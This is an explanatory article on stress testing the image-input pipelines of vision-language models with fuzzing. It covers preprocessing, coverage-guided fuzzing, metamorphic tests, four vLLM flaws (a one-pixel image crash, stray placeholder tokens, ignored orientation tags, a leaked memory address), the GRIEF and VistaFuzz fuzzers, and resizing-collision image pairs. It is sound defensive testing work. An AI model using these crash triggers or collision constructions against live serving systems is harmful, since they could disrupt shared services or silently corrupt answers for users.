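# Stress testing the image inputs of vision-language models: what software fuzzing offers and where it fails

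## How images reach the model and how fuzzing works

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text or a decision. People use VLMs to read scanned forms, answer questions about photographs and operate computers from screenshots. VLMs also process images for AI agents and robot control systems. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in these systems a perception error can lead directly to a bad decision.

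Fuzzing is automated testing that runs software on large numbers of mutated inputs and checks for failures. Programmers have used it since the late 1980s, mostly on software that reads files, typed commands or network traffic. A VLM is awkward to fuzz because an image passes through ordinary file-handling code and then a neural network. Fuzzing suits the file-handling code well, but how much of it suits the network is harder to say and depends on what happens to the image on its way in.

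### From file to answer

The image pathway is the series of steps that turns an image file into the image data passed to the language model: decoding, colour conversion, resizing, tiling, vision encoding and projection. The steps before vision encoding are called preprocessing. Details differ between models, so the example below follows one photograph through one model.

Qwen3-VL-8B is a good choice because it is an open model from Alibaba and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its vision part in detail. Alibaba has released newer models, most recently Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts text, images and video, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Qwen3.5-27B, which came between the two, kept Qwen3-VL-8B's patch size and encoder width, so most of the shapes below also apply to it.

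Suppose someone takes an upright photograph with a phone and sends it as a JPEG file. The phone has stored the image on its side, at 1,000 by 750 pixels.

| Step | What leaves it | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Received file | Compressed bytes | One long string |
| Decoder | Whole numbers from 0 to 255 | 750 × 1,000 × 3 |
| Orientation and colour conversion | The same numbers, upright, as red, green and blue | 1,000 × 750 × 3 |
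| Resize | New pixel values | 992 × 736 × 3 |
| Normalisation | Decimal numbers centred near zero | 3 × 992 × 736 |
| Cutting into patches | One row of numbers per patch | 2,852 × 1,536 |
| Vision encoder | One vector per patch | 2,852 × 1,152 |
| Projection | One vector per group of four patches | 713 × 4,096 |
| Language model | Text | A string |

The decoder reads the picture's dimensions and number of colour components from the header, sets aside memory, and decompresses the rest of the file into rows and columns of colour values. Whoever made the file controls the header, so a decoder that doesn't check it carefully enough can write past the end of that memory.

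Phones often save pixels in the order the sensor delivered them and add a tag with the rotation a viewer should apply. Pillow, the usual Python library for opening images, doesn't apply this rotation unless the calling program asks for it. The program also has to convert every picture to three colour channels, including greyscale scans, which have one, and PNG files with transparency, which have four.

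The processor next resizes the image so that the network can divide it into patches. Jian Hu describes how the image processor of Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the series, makes the height and width whole multiples of the patch size and then flattens the picture into small square patches. Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and later merges them in blocks of two by two, so each side has to be a multiple of 32. A 1,000 by 750 image therefore becomes 992 by 736. To avoid cutting off the edge of the picture, the processor computes each new pixel as a weighted mix of old ones. This changes nearly every value in the array, even though the size barely changes. Very small and very large pictures change more. By default, Qwen2.5-VL scales any image outside the range of 3,136 to 12,845,056 pixels to fit within it.

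Normalisation is arithmetic on each colour value x:

normalised x = (x / 255 − mean) / standard deviation

Each channel has a fixed mean and standard deviation. In Qwen2.5-VL, these are about 0.481 and 0.269 for the red channel, so a red value of 0 becomes −1.79 and 255 becomes 1.93. A program that uses another model's constants, or divides by 255 twice, still produces an array of the right shape.

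The resized photograph yields 62 rows of 46 patches, or 2,852 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model takes video frames in pairs, so the processor duplicates a still image, which doubles each patch to 1,536 numbers.

The neural network begins with the vision encoder, a model from the SigLIP-2 family. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes the vectors through 27 layers, where each vector takes in information from the others. The encoder represents each patch's position using a learned grid of 48 by 48 position vectors, which it resizes to fit the picture, here to 62 by 46. The projection step, which the technical report calls a merger, then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one vector of 4,096 numbers, the same size as the language model's word vectors. These vectors are the visual tokens, and the language model reads them in sequence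 with the tokens of the question. In Qwen3-VL, three more mergers take features from intermediate layers of the encoder, and the model adds the results to its first three language layers.

The number of visual tokens depends on the size of the image. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for Qwen3-VL as height times width divided by (16 × 16 × 4), which comes to 713 for an image of 992 by 736 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL used patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL but 784 in Qwen3-VL.

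Qwen3-VL has no tiling step, but many other models do. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes a typical design that divides the picture into as many as 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a copy of the whole picture shrunk to the same size. Each of these images becomes 256 tokens. If the software cuts the photograph into four rows of three tiles, the encoder receives 13 images, an array of 13 × 3 × 448 × 448, and the language model receives 3,328 tokens. The encoder processes each image separately, so a word that straddles a cut reaches it in two pieces and appears whole only in the shrunken copy.

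The two designs respond differently to a small change in image size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) contrasts the Qwen series, where the token count changes in small steps set by the patch grid, with the InternVL series, where it changes by whole tiles. In both, ordinary code compares the image's dimensions with thresholds to choose a layout. Testers have long looked for bugs on either side of such thresholds, and a fuzzer can do the same by adding or removing a row of pixels.

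### The fuzzing loop

The word "fuzz" was first the name of a program. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace its origin to a rainy night when one of them was working over a dial-up line. Noise on the line added stray characters to what he typed, and these crashed standard UNIX programs. The three then wrote fuzz to produce such noise on purpose. It generated streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and a companion program imitated a terminal so that they could test interactive tools such as text editors. A script ran each tool, looked for the memory dump that UNIX leaves after a crash, and saved it with the input that caused the crash.

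They tried 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On the six systems they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. The lowest rate, 12 of 49 programs, was on IBM's AIX, a commercial release that had gone through product testing. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that had let the Internet worm, an early self-spreading program, break into computers. The paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990.

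The experiment worked on this scale because its criterion for success was so simple. Each run ended in a crash, a hang or success, and a program succeeded if it stopped normally, even if its output was nonsense. Miller used the same criterion for years. The fourth study in the series, *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* by Miller, Cooksey and Moore, still fed programs unstructured random input and counted only crashes and hangs as failures.

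Purely random data is a poor test of an image decoder. A JPEG file begins with a fixed signature, so a decoder rejects almost any random string after reading the first few bytes. Fuzzers for file formats therefore start from a valid file, called the seed, and make a change to it, called a mutation, such as flipping a bit, overwriting a byte, deleting a block or pasting in a piece of another file. Most of the file stays valid, so the damaged part has a chance of reaching the code that runs after the first checks.

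The next advance was to watch which code each input reached. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests has run. In fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer, the compiler adds small recording instructions to the program under test, and the fuzzer reads the record after every run. Xu and colleagues credit this branch feedback with a marked gain in efficiency over random testing. The loop is short:

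```
corpus = the starting seeds
seen   = the branches those seeds reach

repeat until time runs out:
    seed  = choose one input from corpus
    input = mutate(seed)
    outcome, branches = run(program, input)

    if outcome is a crash or a hang:
        save input as a failure
    else if branches contains something not in seen:
        add input to corpus
        add branches to seen
```

The important line adds an input to the corpus. An input that causes no crash can still become a seed if it reaches code that no earlier input reached.

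A toy image parser might have two nested checks. In its invented format, the first byte gives the colour type and the second gives the number of entries in the palette, the list of colours the picture uses.

```
parse(file):
    if file[0] == 3:          # the picture uses a palette
        if file[1] == 0:      # the palette has no entries
            read palette[0]   # reads memory that is not there: crash
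```

The seed is a valid 100-byte file whose first two bytes are 2 and 16, so it fails both checks. Each mutation makes two changes, and each change writes a random value from 0 to 255 at a random position in the file. A single change has a 1 in 25,600 chance of putting a particular value in a particular position.

A blind fuzzer always mutates the original seed, so a single mutation has to get both bytes right. The chance of that is 2 in 25,600², or about 1 in 328 million. At a thousand runs a second, the fuzzer would need nearly four days on average.

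With coverage feedback, the fuzzer first needs to pass only the outer check. Either of the two changes can do this, so it takes about 12,800 runs. The parser does not crash, but the fuzzer keeps the input because it reached a new branch. The corpus now holds two files. If the fuzzer picks between them evenly, half of its runs start from a file whose first byte is already 3 and need only the right second byte, which takes about 25,600 more runs. The total is about 38,400 runs, which the same machine finishes in under 40 seconds. Blind mutation has to pass both checks in the same run, so their odds multiply, whereas the guided fuzzer can pass them one at a time, and the gap widens with every further nested check.

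The advantage disappears when a program compares many bytes in a single step. A test of a four-byte signature has one branch for "equal" and one for "different", so a guess with three correct bytes takes the same branch as a guess with none, and random guessing succeeds on average once in 4.3 billion tries. This is one reason why good seeds matter so much, as a real photograph already contains the right signature.

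The fuzzing loop is best suited to the image decoder and, to a lesser degree, the code that converts colours, resizes images and chooses tiles. These programs have many branches, and unusual files take unusual routes through them. The vision encoder, however, runs the same sequence of matrix multiplications on two photographs of equal size, even if one shows a cat and the other a stop sign. Only the numbers in the arrays differ. Code coverage of the encoder therefore stops growing after the first few images, leaving the fuzzer with no basis for choosing one mutated image over another. Researchers have proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, a family of measures of how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests has produced.

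The other half of the loop, the test for failure, also needs replacing. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right for a given input. Miller's oracle was the operating system, which reports a crash regardless of the program's purpose. A VLM that counts four apples when there are five doesn't crash, so the operating system reports nothing. A person can supply the right answer by looking at the picture, but a fuzzer may produce thousands of pictures an hour, too many to check by hand.

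A metamorphic relation partly solves this problem. It is a rule about how outputs for related inputs should compare, and testers can use it when they don't know the right answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a horizontal flip, where a model should count the same number of objects in a picture and in its mirror image. If the two counts differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the true count. In this case the flip is an answer-preserving mutation, meaning that the correct answer is the same for the mutated image as for the seed. Whether a mutation preserves the answer depends on the question, since the same flip changes the correct answer to "Which hand is holding the cup?" and can make a street sign unreadable. Equal counts are also weak evidence that the model is right, because it can make the same mistake on both images.

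### Three kinds of failure

A crash is the easiest failure to recognise. If a JPEG file is cut off halfway and the decoder reads past the end of the data, the process may crash, and the operating system records the event. In less severe cases, the software raises an error and the user gets no answer. A fuzzer can detect both failures regardless of what the photograph shows, and running the saved file again usually reproduces them.

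Silently altered image data leaves no such trace. If the loading code ignores the orientation tag on the phone photograph, the picture arrives on its side, the processor resizes it to 736 by 992 pixels, and the model receives 713 visual tokens, the same number as for the upright version. All the arrays still have legal shapes and contain values within the legal range. Mishandled transparency can do worse damage. Many PNG files store black as the colour of their transparent pixels, so if the software drops the transparency channel, black lettering on a clear background becomes a solid black rectangle. To find such faults, a tester needs a reference for comparison, such as the output of a second decoder. The comparison must allow for some differences, because two correct JPEG decoders can round the same pixel differently, and two correct resizing methods will produce different values for most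 pixels.

A model can give a wrong answer because data was altered, but also when every earlier step has worked as designed. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) show a case with the model MiniCPM-V-4.5 in which two versions of a picture differ by one pixel in height. The software cuts one version into four tiles and the other into two. The correct answer is 24, the number below the name "LOPEZ" in the image, but the model answers 1 after the tiling changes. Both replies are fluent and properly formed, and both runs end normally, so by Miller's rule both count as successes. A confirmed failure is a wrong output on a valid input whose correct answer has been checked, so someone has to establish that the number in the picture is 24 before the second run can be recorded as one.

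## Crashes in the software that serves the model

A company that offers a VLM to many users runs it inside a serving engine, a program that keeps the model loaded on graphics processors, accepts requests over the network, processes several at once and returns the answers. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, opens the user's image, converts the colours and passes the result to the model's own image processor, so it contains the kind of branching code that suits fuzzing. A crash in the engine does more damage than a crash in one of Miller's UNIX utilities, because many people share one engine and one bad image can interrupt service for all of them.

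Four vLLM flaws that became public in 2026 show what a fuzzer could find in model-serving software and what it would miss. Each has a severity score from 0 to 10 and a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws.

### A one-pixel image

CVE-2026-22773 lets a user crash a vLLM server by sending a one-pixel image. It affects models that use Idefics3, a VLM design from Hugging Face. OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models via image payload* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes the failure in SmolVLM-Instruct, a small Idefics3 model.

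The decoder correctly produces an array of shape (1, 1, 3), for one pixel high, one pixel wide and three colour channels. But some programs put the channels first, as in the normalised photograph from the earlier example. If nobody states the order, the software has to infer it from the shape. This is easy for an array of 1,000 × 750 × 3, since no ordinary picture has 1,000 colour channels. But an array of shape (1, 1, 3) could also be a greyscale picture with one channel, one pixel high and three pixels wide, and the image processor treats it that way.

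The misreading changes the picture's proportions, which SmolVLM uses to choose a tiling. By default, SmolVLM enlarges a picture until the longer side is 1,536 pixels, cuts it into tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and adds a copy of the whole picture at the size of one tile. If the tiles don't fit exactly, it first stretches the picture to fill the last tiles.

| Reading of (1, 1, 3) | Height × width | After enlarging | Tiles, with the extra copy |
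|---|---|---|---|
| Channels last (correct) | 1 × 1 | 1,536 × 1,536 | 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 |
| Channels first (wrong) | 1 × 3 | 512 × 1,536 | 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 |

According to OSV, vLLM counted 17 tiles ("patches" in its code), but its array held only 9. Those are the totals for the two readings, so one part of the software probably counted tiles for the real picture while another split the misread one into tiles.

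vLLM then has to divide the encoder's output among the images it came from. It does this with a function from PyTorch, the library that runs the network, which splits an array into pieces of given lengths. vLLM asked for a piece of length 17 from an array of length 9, and PyTorch raised an error. Nothing in vLLM caught the error, so it ended EngineCore, the process that runs the model, and the whole server stopped. PyTorch's check prevented an impossible split, but vLLM had no code to turn the error into a refusal of one request.

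OSV lists two suggested fixes. One is to reject images below a minimum size, which would stop this particular input. The other is to catch the error and reject only the request that caused it, which would also contain any other miscount that reaches the same line.

The flaw affects versions from 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.12.0, according to *CVE-2026-22773 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate, with a score of 6.5, in *CVE-2026-22773*, which lists NVD's score as 7.5. The scores differ because Red Hat assumes the attacker needs an ordinary account on the service, while NVD assumes anyone can send the image.

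### A missing image, a distorted image and a leaked address

Text alone can trigger CVE-2026-44222. Models such as Qwen2.5-VL use reserved placeholder tokens to mark where the visual tokens belong in the text. The software normally inserts these when a user attaches a picture, but vLLM also accepted them when a user typed them. GCVE's database entry *GHSA-HPV8-X276-M59F* (2026) describes the resulting error. vLLM assigned each visual token a position by looking up the grid of its image, which consists of the number of frames, rows and columns. For the phone photograph in Qwen3-VL, the grid would be 1, 62 and 46. With no image attached, the list of grids was empty, and Python raised an error when the code tried to read an entry without checking that one existed.

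The user received an HTTP 500 (internal server error) response. In some deployments the worker process also exited, and capacity stayed reduced until someone restarted it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 and rates the severity as medium, with a score of 6.5. Red Hat's *Bug 2476840 (CVE-2026-44222)* (2026) rates the severity as high.

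OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) describes CVE-2026-12491, a flaw in which vLLM ignored the orientation tag on photographs. The flaw does not cause crashes. vLLM had a function with an option for rotating images, but the person who reported the flaw found no calls to it outside the project's tests.

The same entry covers transparency. A PNG file can store transparency in a fourth channel or in a separate block of data that marks certain colours as transparent. vLLM handled the fourth channel correctly by blending the picture onto a background. It did not check for the separate block, so the ordinary conversion to red, green and blue made the hidden parts solid. For animated images, vLLM loaded only the first frame.

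MITRE's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) classifies the flaw as a misinterpretation of input and gives it a severity score of 4.8. The affected versions run from 0.11.0 up to but not including 0.24.0. The low score reflects a limited effect on the server, but a wrong reading with no warning could matter more than an outage to someone who relies on a VLM to read scanned forms.

The most severe of the four is CVE-2026-22778, which Spain's national cybersecurity institute scores at 9.8, or critical (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-22778*, 2026). When a user sent an invalid image, Pillow raised an error and vLLM returned the error text, which contained an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses to make other memory flaws harder to exploit, and the leaked address weakened that protection. NVD lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as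 affected.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) explains that the repair was incomplete because the developers had added code to remove addresses at four places where vLLM handles errors, but other parts of the program still sent raw error text to users. Testers therefore need to check error messages on every route by which the server can send a reply.

### Which mutations would reach these flaws

| Flaw | Mutation | What the tester can observe |
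|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22773 | Shrink the image to 1 × 1 pixel | The server stops |
| CVE-2026-44222 | Put an image placeholder in the text and attach no image | Status 500, and sometimes a dead worker |
| CVE-2026-12491 | Change the orientation tag or the way the file stores transparency | A normal reply based on altered image data |
| CVE-2026-22778 | Damage the file so that the decoder rejects it | An error message containing a memory address |

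The method of choosing image sizes greatly affects how long a fuzzer takes to find the one-pixel flaw. A fuzzer that picks the height and width at random between 1 and 1,000 has a one in a million chance of choosing 1 × 1. If it picks each side from a list of ten boundary values, such as 1, the tile size and the tile size plus one, the chance is one in a hundred. At one request a second, the expected wait falls from more than 11 days to under two minutes.

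To change an image's dimensions, the fuzzer should resize the seed and save it as a new, valid file rather than flip bytes in the existing one. In a PNG file, a checksum covers the width and height, so a decoder will usually reject a file if only those numbers have changed.

No change to an image file can trigger CVE-2026-44222, so the fuzzer has to mutate the whole request. Random characters are very unlikely to form a reserved token, but many fuzzers accept a dictionary of strings that have a special meaning to the program. A tester can fill this dictionary from the model's published list of reserved tokens, then vary the number of placeholders and the number of images separately. With zero, one or two of each, there are nine combinations, and the two counts differ in six.

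The status code helps sort the results. Codes in the 400s mean the client sent a bad request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. A server that answers a mismatched request with a 400 has behaved correctly, so a fuzzer shouldn't count every error as a bug. But if the fuzzer counts only crashes that stop the whole server, it will miss CVE-2026-44222 in deployments where the worker survives.

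Almost any random damage to an image file would trigger the error behind CVE-2026-22778. But the server keeps running, so a fuzzer that saves only crashes would miss the bug. To find it, the fuzzer would have to save the error replies and search them for text that looks like a memory address.

A crash detector would never find CVE-2026-12491, and code coverage offers little help. The orientation fault is a missing function call, and coverage measures only code that exists. The faulty conversion of transparent PNG files runs on every such image, so a coverage tool marks it as tested.

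A better test uses two files that should look identical. One stores the picture upright, and the other stores it on its side with the matching orientation tag. If both files use a lossless format, the arrays should match exactly after loading. A tester can check this metamorphic relation without running the model, and can try all eight legal values of the orientation tag. A similar pair can compare the two ways of storing transparency, as long as both files are blended onto the same background.

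Hangs are harder to recognise because the normal response time depends on the image. Under its default limits, Qwen2.5-VL can turn an image into as few as 4 visual tokens or as many as 16,384. A time limit short enough to catch a stall on a small icon would therefore flag a large scan as a hang. Testers can follow each test with a small, ordinary request whose usual response time they know. If that request also stalls, the problem has spread beyond the mutated image.

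The public records don't show that fuzzing found any of these four flaws. MITRE lists the method of discovery as unknown for both CVE-2026-44222 and the leaked address (*CVE-2026-22778*, 2026). GCVE credits Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu of Ant Group with reporting the placeholder flaw, but does not explain how they found it. The OSV entry on the one-pixel image gives no method either. The entry on orientation and transparency discusses the order of function calls and an unused option, which suggests that someone read the source code, though a strange answer from a model may have prompted them to look.

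### Fuzzing the serving engine

Fuzzing has found other flaws in vLLM. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that mutates schedules of requests. A schedule sets out what each client sends, when, and whether it later cancels. GRIEF shifts the timing, adds or removes events and joins parts of different schedules. It uses measurements such as delay and memory use to choose which schedules to mutate further.

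The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of two serving engines, vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type adds up to 13. Developers have confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. The researchers name only one of the two, CVE-2026-7141, which is separate from the four image-related flaws.

After about two minutes of fuzzing, GRIEF found a conventional crash in SGLang. A schedule of 53 events triggered it, even though the server accepted each kind of request on its own. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the server's log showed mostly normal activity just beforehand. Because GRIEF had saved the full schedule, the researchers could replay it and crash a fresh server in about ten seconds.

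A server can also become nearly unusable without crashing, so a running process is weak evidence of a working service. In one finding, a single client repeatedly sent a valid request to vLLM while eight others used the server normally. Before the repeated requests began, the other clients typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of a reply. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of their requests received a first token, and the typical wait was 18.8 seconds. vLLM kept running and reported no error, and service returned to normal when the client stopped.

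GRIEF also found silent corruption. Serving engines store intermediate results from earlier text for reuse, and a flaw let one request pick up outdated results from another. In one test, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15. It answered 87 when the request ran alone, but when a harmful request ran beside it, the model left out the 24 and answered 63. It gave this wrong answer in all ten trials, in fluent and well-formed text.

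To separate corruption from ordinary variation, GRIEF replays the request under controlled conditions and finds the first token at which the two replies differ. It then computes

Δ = log-probability of the replayed token − log-probability of the original token

using the model's probabilities in the replay. If the original token is among the likeliest candidates and Δ is small, the model was close to a tie and GRIEF dismisses the case. Otherwise, it reports a fault. The test can show that the server treated the same request differently on two occasions, but it can't show that the model's usual answer is correct.

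The same approach could work for requests with images, since a tester can send the same file twice. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which take only text, so they did not test the image pathway. They also cite an earlier study in which more than 35% of bugs in such engines showed up as something other than a crash.

### Fuzzing an image library

Serving engines and image processors rely on general-purpose libraries for much of their work. OpenCV, one of the most popular, has functions for converting, resizing and analysing pictures. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of OpenCV Library* (Duan, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) tested 330 of its functions with the tool VistaFuzz.

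VistaFuzz mutates the arguments of function calls, which often have to be compatible with each other. For example, a function that takes two images may require them to have the same size and number type. If a fuzzer chooses each argument at random, the function will reject most calls before running the code worth testing.

VistaFuzz gets the rules from OpenCV's documentation. The language model GPT-4 converts the text for each function into a standard record. The record gives each argument's default value, type, size and permitted range, whether the fuzzer may change the argument, and whether it depends on another argument. VistaFuzz then generates the arguments in order. It might create an image of random height and width, then copy its size and type to a second image that has to match. It also varies the contents by adding noise, masking some values or dividing them by a whole number.

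For 32 of the functions, the documentation listed the arguments without explaining them. GPT-4 supplied explanations based on arguments with similar names elsewhere in the library. These may be wrong, since an argument called "scale" may change the size of a picture in one function and the brightness of the output in another. The 32 functions made up 9.7% of the total but accounted for 5 of the 17 reports. Developers confirmed only two of those five, so the evidence that poorly documented functions contain more bugs is weak.

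VistaFuzz made 600 calls to each function, which took 3.2 hours in total. It checked for crashes, exceptions on calls that followed the documentation, and unexpected NaN values ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). It found most of the bugs early, with 9 after 200 calls per function and 14 after 400. It found no more when the calls were increased from 600 to 1,000.

Duan and colleagues' own breakdown of the 17 reports shows that developers confirmed 10 as new bugs and had fixed five of those. Five others were already known, and two were false alarms caused by errors in the documentation. The paper still describes all 17 as new, and its counts by type add up to 21, not 17. The 10 confirmed bugs are the safest measure, with three crashes, one NaN result and six exceptions.

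For comparison, the researchers adapted DocTer, an earlier tool that extracts constraints from the documentation of deep-learning libraries. They used VistaFuzz's method to generate calls from DocTer's constraints.

| | VistaFuzz | DocTer's constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints extracted | 2,797 | 528 |
| Calls that ran successfully | 99.39% | 8.74% |
| Lines of code run | 48,902 | 7,829 |
| Bugs reported | 17 | 3 |

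The gap is partly due to using DocTer outside its intended setting. The researchers also considered several other fuzzers, but either could not run them on OpenCV or could not get valid calls from them. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (Duan, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) later extended VistaFuzz to twelve libraries and made a fairer comparison with DocTer on TensorFlow, a deep-learning library that DocTer supports. VistaFuzz ran 49,283 lines of code and DocTer ran 47,944, a difference of less than 3%.

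The extended version replaced GPT-4 with an open model that runs locally. It reported nine issues in a newer release of OpenCV. Developers confirmed all nine and had fixed seven by August 2026. The paper classed eight of the nine as crashes, but this category now included unexpected exceptions, so the count is not comparable with the three crashes in the earlier study.

One of these bugs came from an input that, like the one-pixel image, was valid but had unusual geometry. OpenCV's cornerSubPix function refines the positions of corners in a picture by examining a small window around each one. VistaFuzz gave it a picture of 500 by 500 pixels and a corner about half a pixel from the edge. The corner was inside the picture, as the documentation required, but the window extended past the edge and the function failed.

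The 2026 study also found that 58.5% of the OpenCV functions had at least one link between arguments. When the researchers stopped VistaFuzz from following these links, the share of calls to those functions that succeeded fell from 98.8% to 31.6%. Across the whole library, the number of lines of code run fell from 48,670 to 41,678, and the number of issues found fell from nine to six.

Other changes barely affected coverage but greatly affected the number of bugs found, even in ordinary software. In PyTorch, VistaFuzz found nine issues when it could insert infinities and NaN values into the inputs. Without them, the number of lines it ran fell by less than 1%, but it found only five issues. The fuzzer still reached the code containing the missing bugs, but those bugs appeared only with particular values.

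For the image pathway, the largest gap in VistaFuzz's OpenCV tests is that Duan and colleagues excluded 55 functions that read files. Their results therefore provide little evidence about image decoders, where malformed files do the most damage. VistaFuzz also can't detect a wrong result made of ordinary numbers. All 600 calls would pass even if a resizing function shifted every picture by one pixel or blurred away its small print.

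## What resizing an image can hide

A resizing function can work as its programmers intended and still remove detail needed to answer correctly. Shrinking an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 448 by 448 leaves one pixel for every four, so many different large images must produce the same small one. This is harmless if the large images differ only in noise, but if they have different correct answers, the small image doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them.

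*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents AliasForge, a program that builds pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but become identical, bit for bit, after preprocessing. AliasForge uses only the resizing code, not the model's weights or answers.

### How two images become one

The simplest case is a box filter that halves the width of a picture by averaging each pair of neighbouring columns. If one column in each pair gets brighter and the other gets darker by the same amount, the average stays the same.

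| | Four columns of one row | After halving the width |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 100, 100, 140, 140 | 100, 140 |
| Change | +20, −20, +20, −20 | 0, 0 |
| Second image | 120, 80, 160, 120 | 100, 140 |

Any change of +k and −k works, as long as the new values stay between 0 and 255. Repeating the change across a block of rows draws a band of fine light and dark stripes that a person can see at full size. A picture with two of these bands and a picture with three shrink to the same array, although the correct answers to "How many bands are there?" differ. Image libraries usually shrink the width first and then the height, so the difference is gone before the second pass.

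The match is exact because of the way the library does its arithmetic. Pillow stores each filter weight as a whole number, multiplied by about 4.2 million to keep precision. It multiplies pixels by weights, adds up the results, and only then scales the total back down and rounds it. Until the rounding, resizing a row x is multiplication by a fixed matrix of integers, K. If a change v satisfies Kv = 0, then

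K(x + v) = Kx + Kv = Kx

for every row x. Both images therefore enter the rounding step with the same numbers and leave it with the same numbers.

Many VLMs use a bicubic filter, which needs a more elaborate pattern. When Pillow's bicubic filter halves the width, it computes each output pixel from a window of eight input columns. Their weights, in 256ths, are −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3. The window moves two columns at a time, so each input column affects four output pixels. Adding 20 to one of the two middle columns and subtracting 20 from the other cancels out in that window, but it changes the output pixels on either side by about 3.

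The pattern +1, −3, +3, −1 cancels everywhere. It overlaps five windows, and the sum is zero in each:

| Weights that the pattern meets | Sum |
|---|---|
| −3, −9 (last two entries only) | −9 + 9 = 0 |
| −3, −9, 29, 111 | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| 29, 111, 111, 29 | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| 111, 29, −9, −3 | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| −9, −3 (first two entries only) | −9 + 9 = 0 |

Multiplying the pattern by a whole number raises its contrast, and the changes still cancel out. Cakiroglu and colleagues used a factor of 20, which changes the columns by +20, −60, +60 and −20.

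### When the pixel range rules a pattern out

Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that every downscaler with integer weights has cancelling patterns, which are changes to the input that leave the output the same. At a reduction of 1.5×, for instance, every three input columns become two output columns, which leaves more unknowns than equations. But some of these patterns don't fit in an image, because they require changing a pixel by more than 255, and a pixel with 256 possible values can't change by that much.

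For the bicubic filter at 2×, the largest entry is 3, and no pattern away from the edges of the picture has a smaller maximum. At 1.5×, every such pattern contains an entry of at least 28 billion. The weights reduce to small whole numbers at 2× but are in the millions at 1.5×, where the entries of the basic pattern come from products of two weights with only a small common factor to divide out.

This formula covers only some ratios. For the rest, AliasForge searches windows of 32 columns. The whole-number patterns that cancel within a window form a lattice, meaning that adding or subtracting any two of them gives another. A standard algorithm finds short patterns in the lattice and gives a lower limit on the size of the shortest. If AliasForge finds a pattern with no entry above 255, it can build a pair. If the lower limit shows that every pattern needs an entry above 255, AliasForge rules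 out the construction. Otherwise the case stays unresolved.

The researchers applied this test to 20 configurations, each pairing a released model's bicubic resizer with a stated input and output size. The test was conclusive for all 20.

| Reduction | Configurations | Verdict | Largest entry in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 11 | Constructible | 3 |
| 3× | 3 | Constructible | 13 |
| 4× | 2 | Constructible | 5 |
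| 6× | 1 | Constructible | 2 |
| 1.5× | 2 | Ruled out | – |
| 2.5× | 1 | Ruled out | – |

Four of the 20 use image sizes other than the model's defaults, so their verdicts don't apply to the model as people normally run it.

A slight change in the reduction factor can determine whether a usable pattern exists. With the bicubic filter, reducing an image by exactly 3× allows a pattern with entries up to 13, but at 3.01× some entry would have to be at least 735. Changing the filter is a less reliable remedy. The bilinear filter has a usable pattern at 3.01×, and Lanczos has none at 2× or 3× but does at 6× and 8×.

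"Ruled out" here applies only to patterns whose changes cancel exactly, and which therefore work on any picture with room for them. At 2.5×, it applies only to those that repeat one row of changes across selected rows, as in the striped bands. A resizer at 1.5× also produces fewer pixels than it receives, so some different images must still produce the same output. In some cases this happens because rounding hides a small change, and whether it does depends on the rest of the picture.

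### Why more reasoning cannot help

Suppose someone shows a model one image from a pair and proposes the answer "three bands", which is true of the first image and false of the second. If the model accepts the answer for the first image with probability p, it also accepts it for the second with probability p, because it receives the same data. Its average accuracy on the pair is

½ [p + (1 − p)] = ½

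whatever the value of p. Longer reasoning, a vote among many attempts or a second look at the same array may change p, but it changes p equally for both images. If such pairs make up 10% of a test and the model answers everything else perfectly, its accuracy is 95%.

The theorem assumes that all the information the language model gets from the image passes through the stage where the two images collide. A separate high-resolution branch breaks this assumption, and so does a tool that crops the original file. The theorem also assumes that the question and text-generation settings are the same for both images, and that any randomness is independent of the image.

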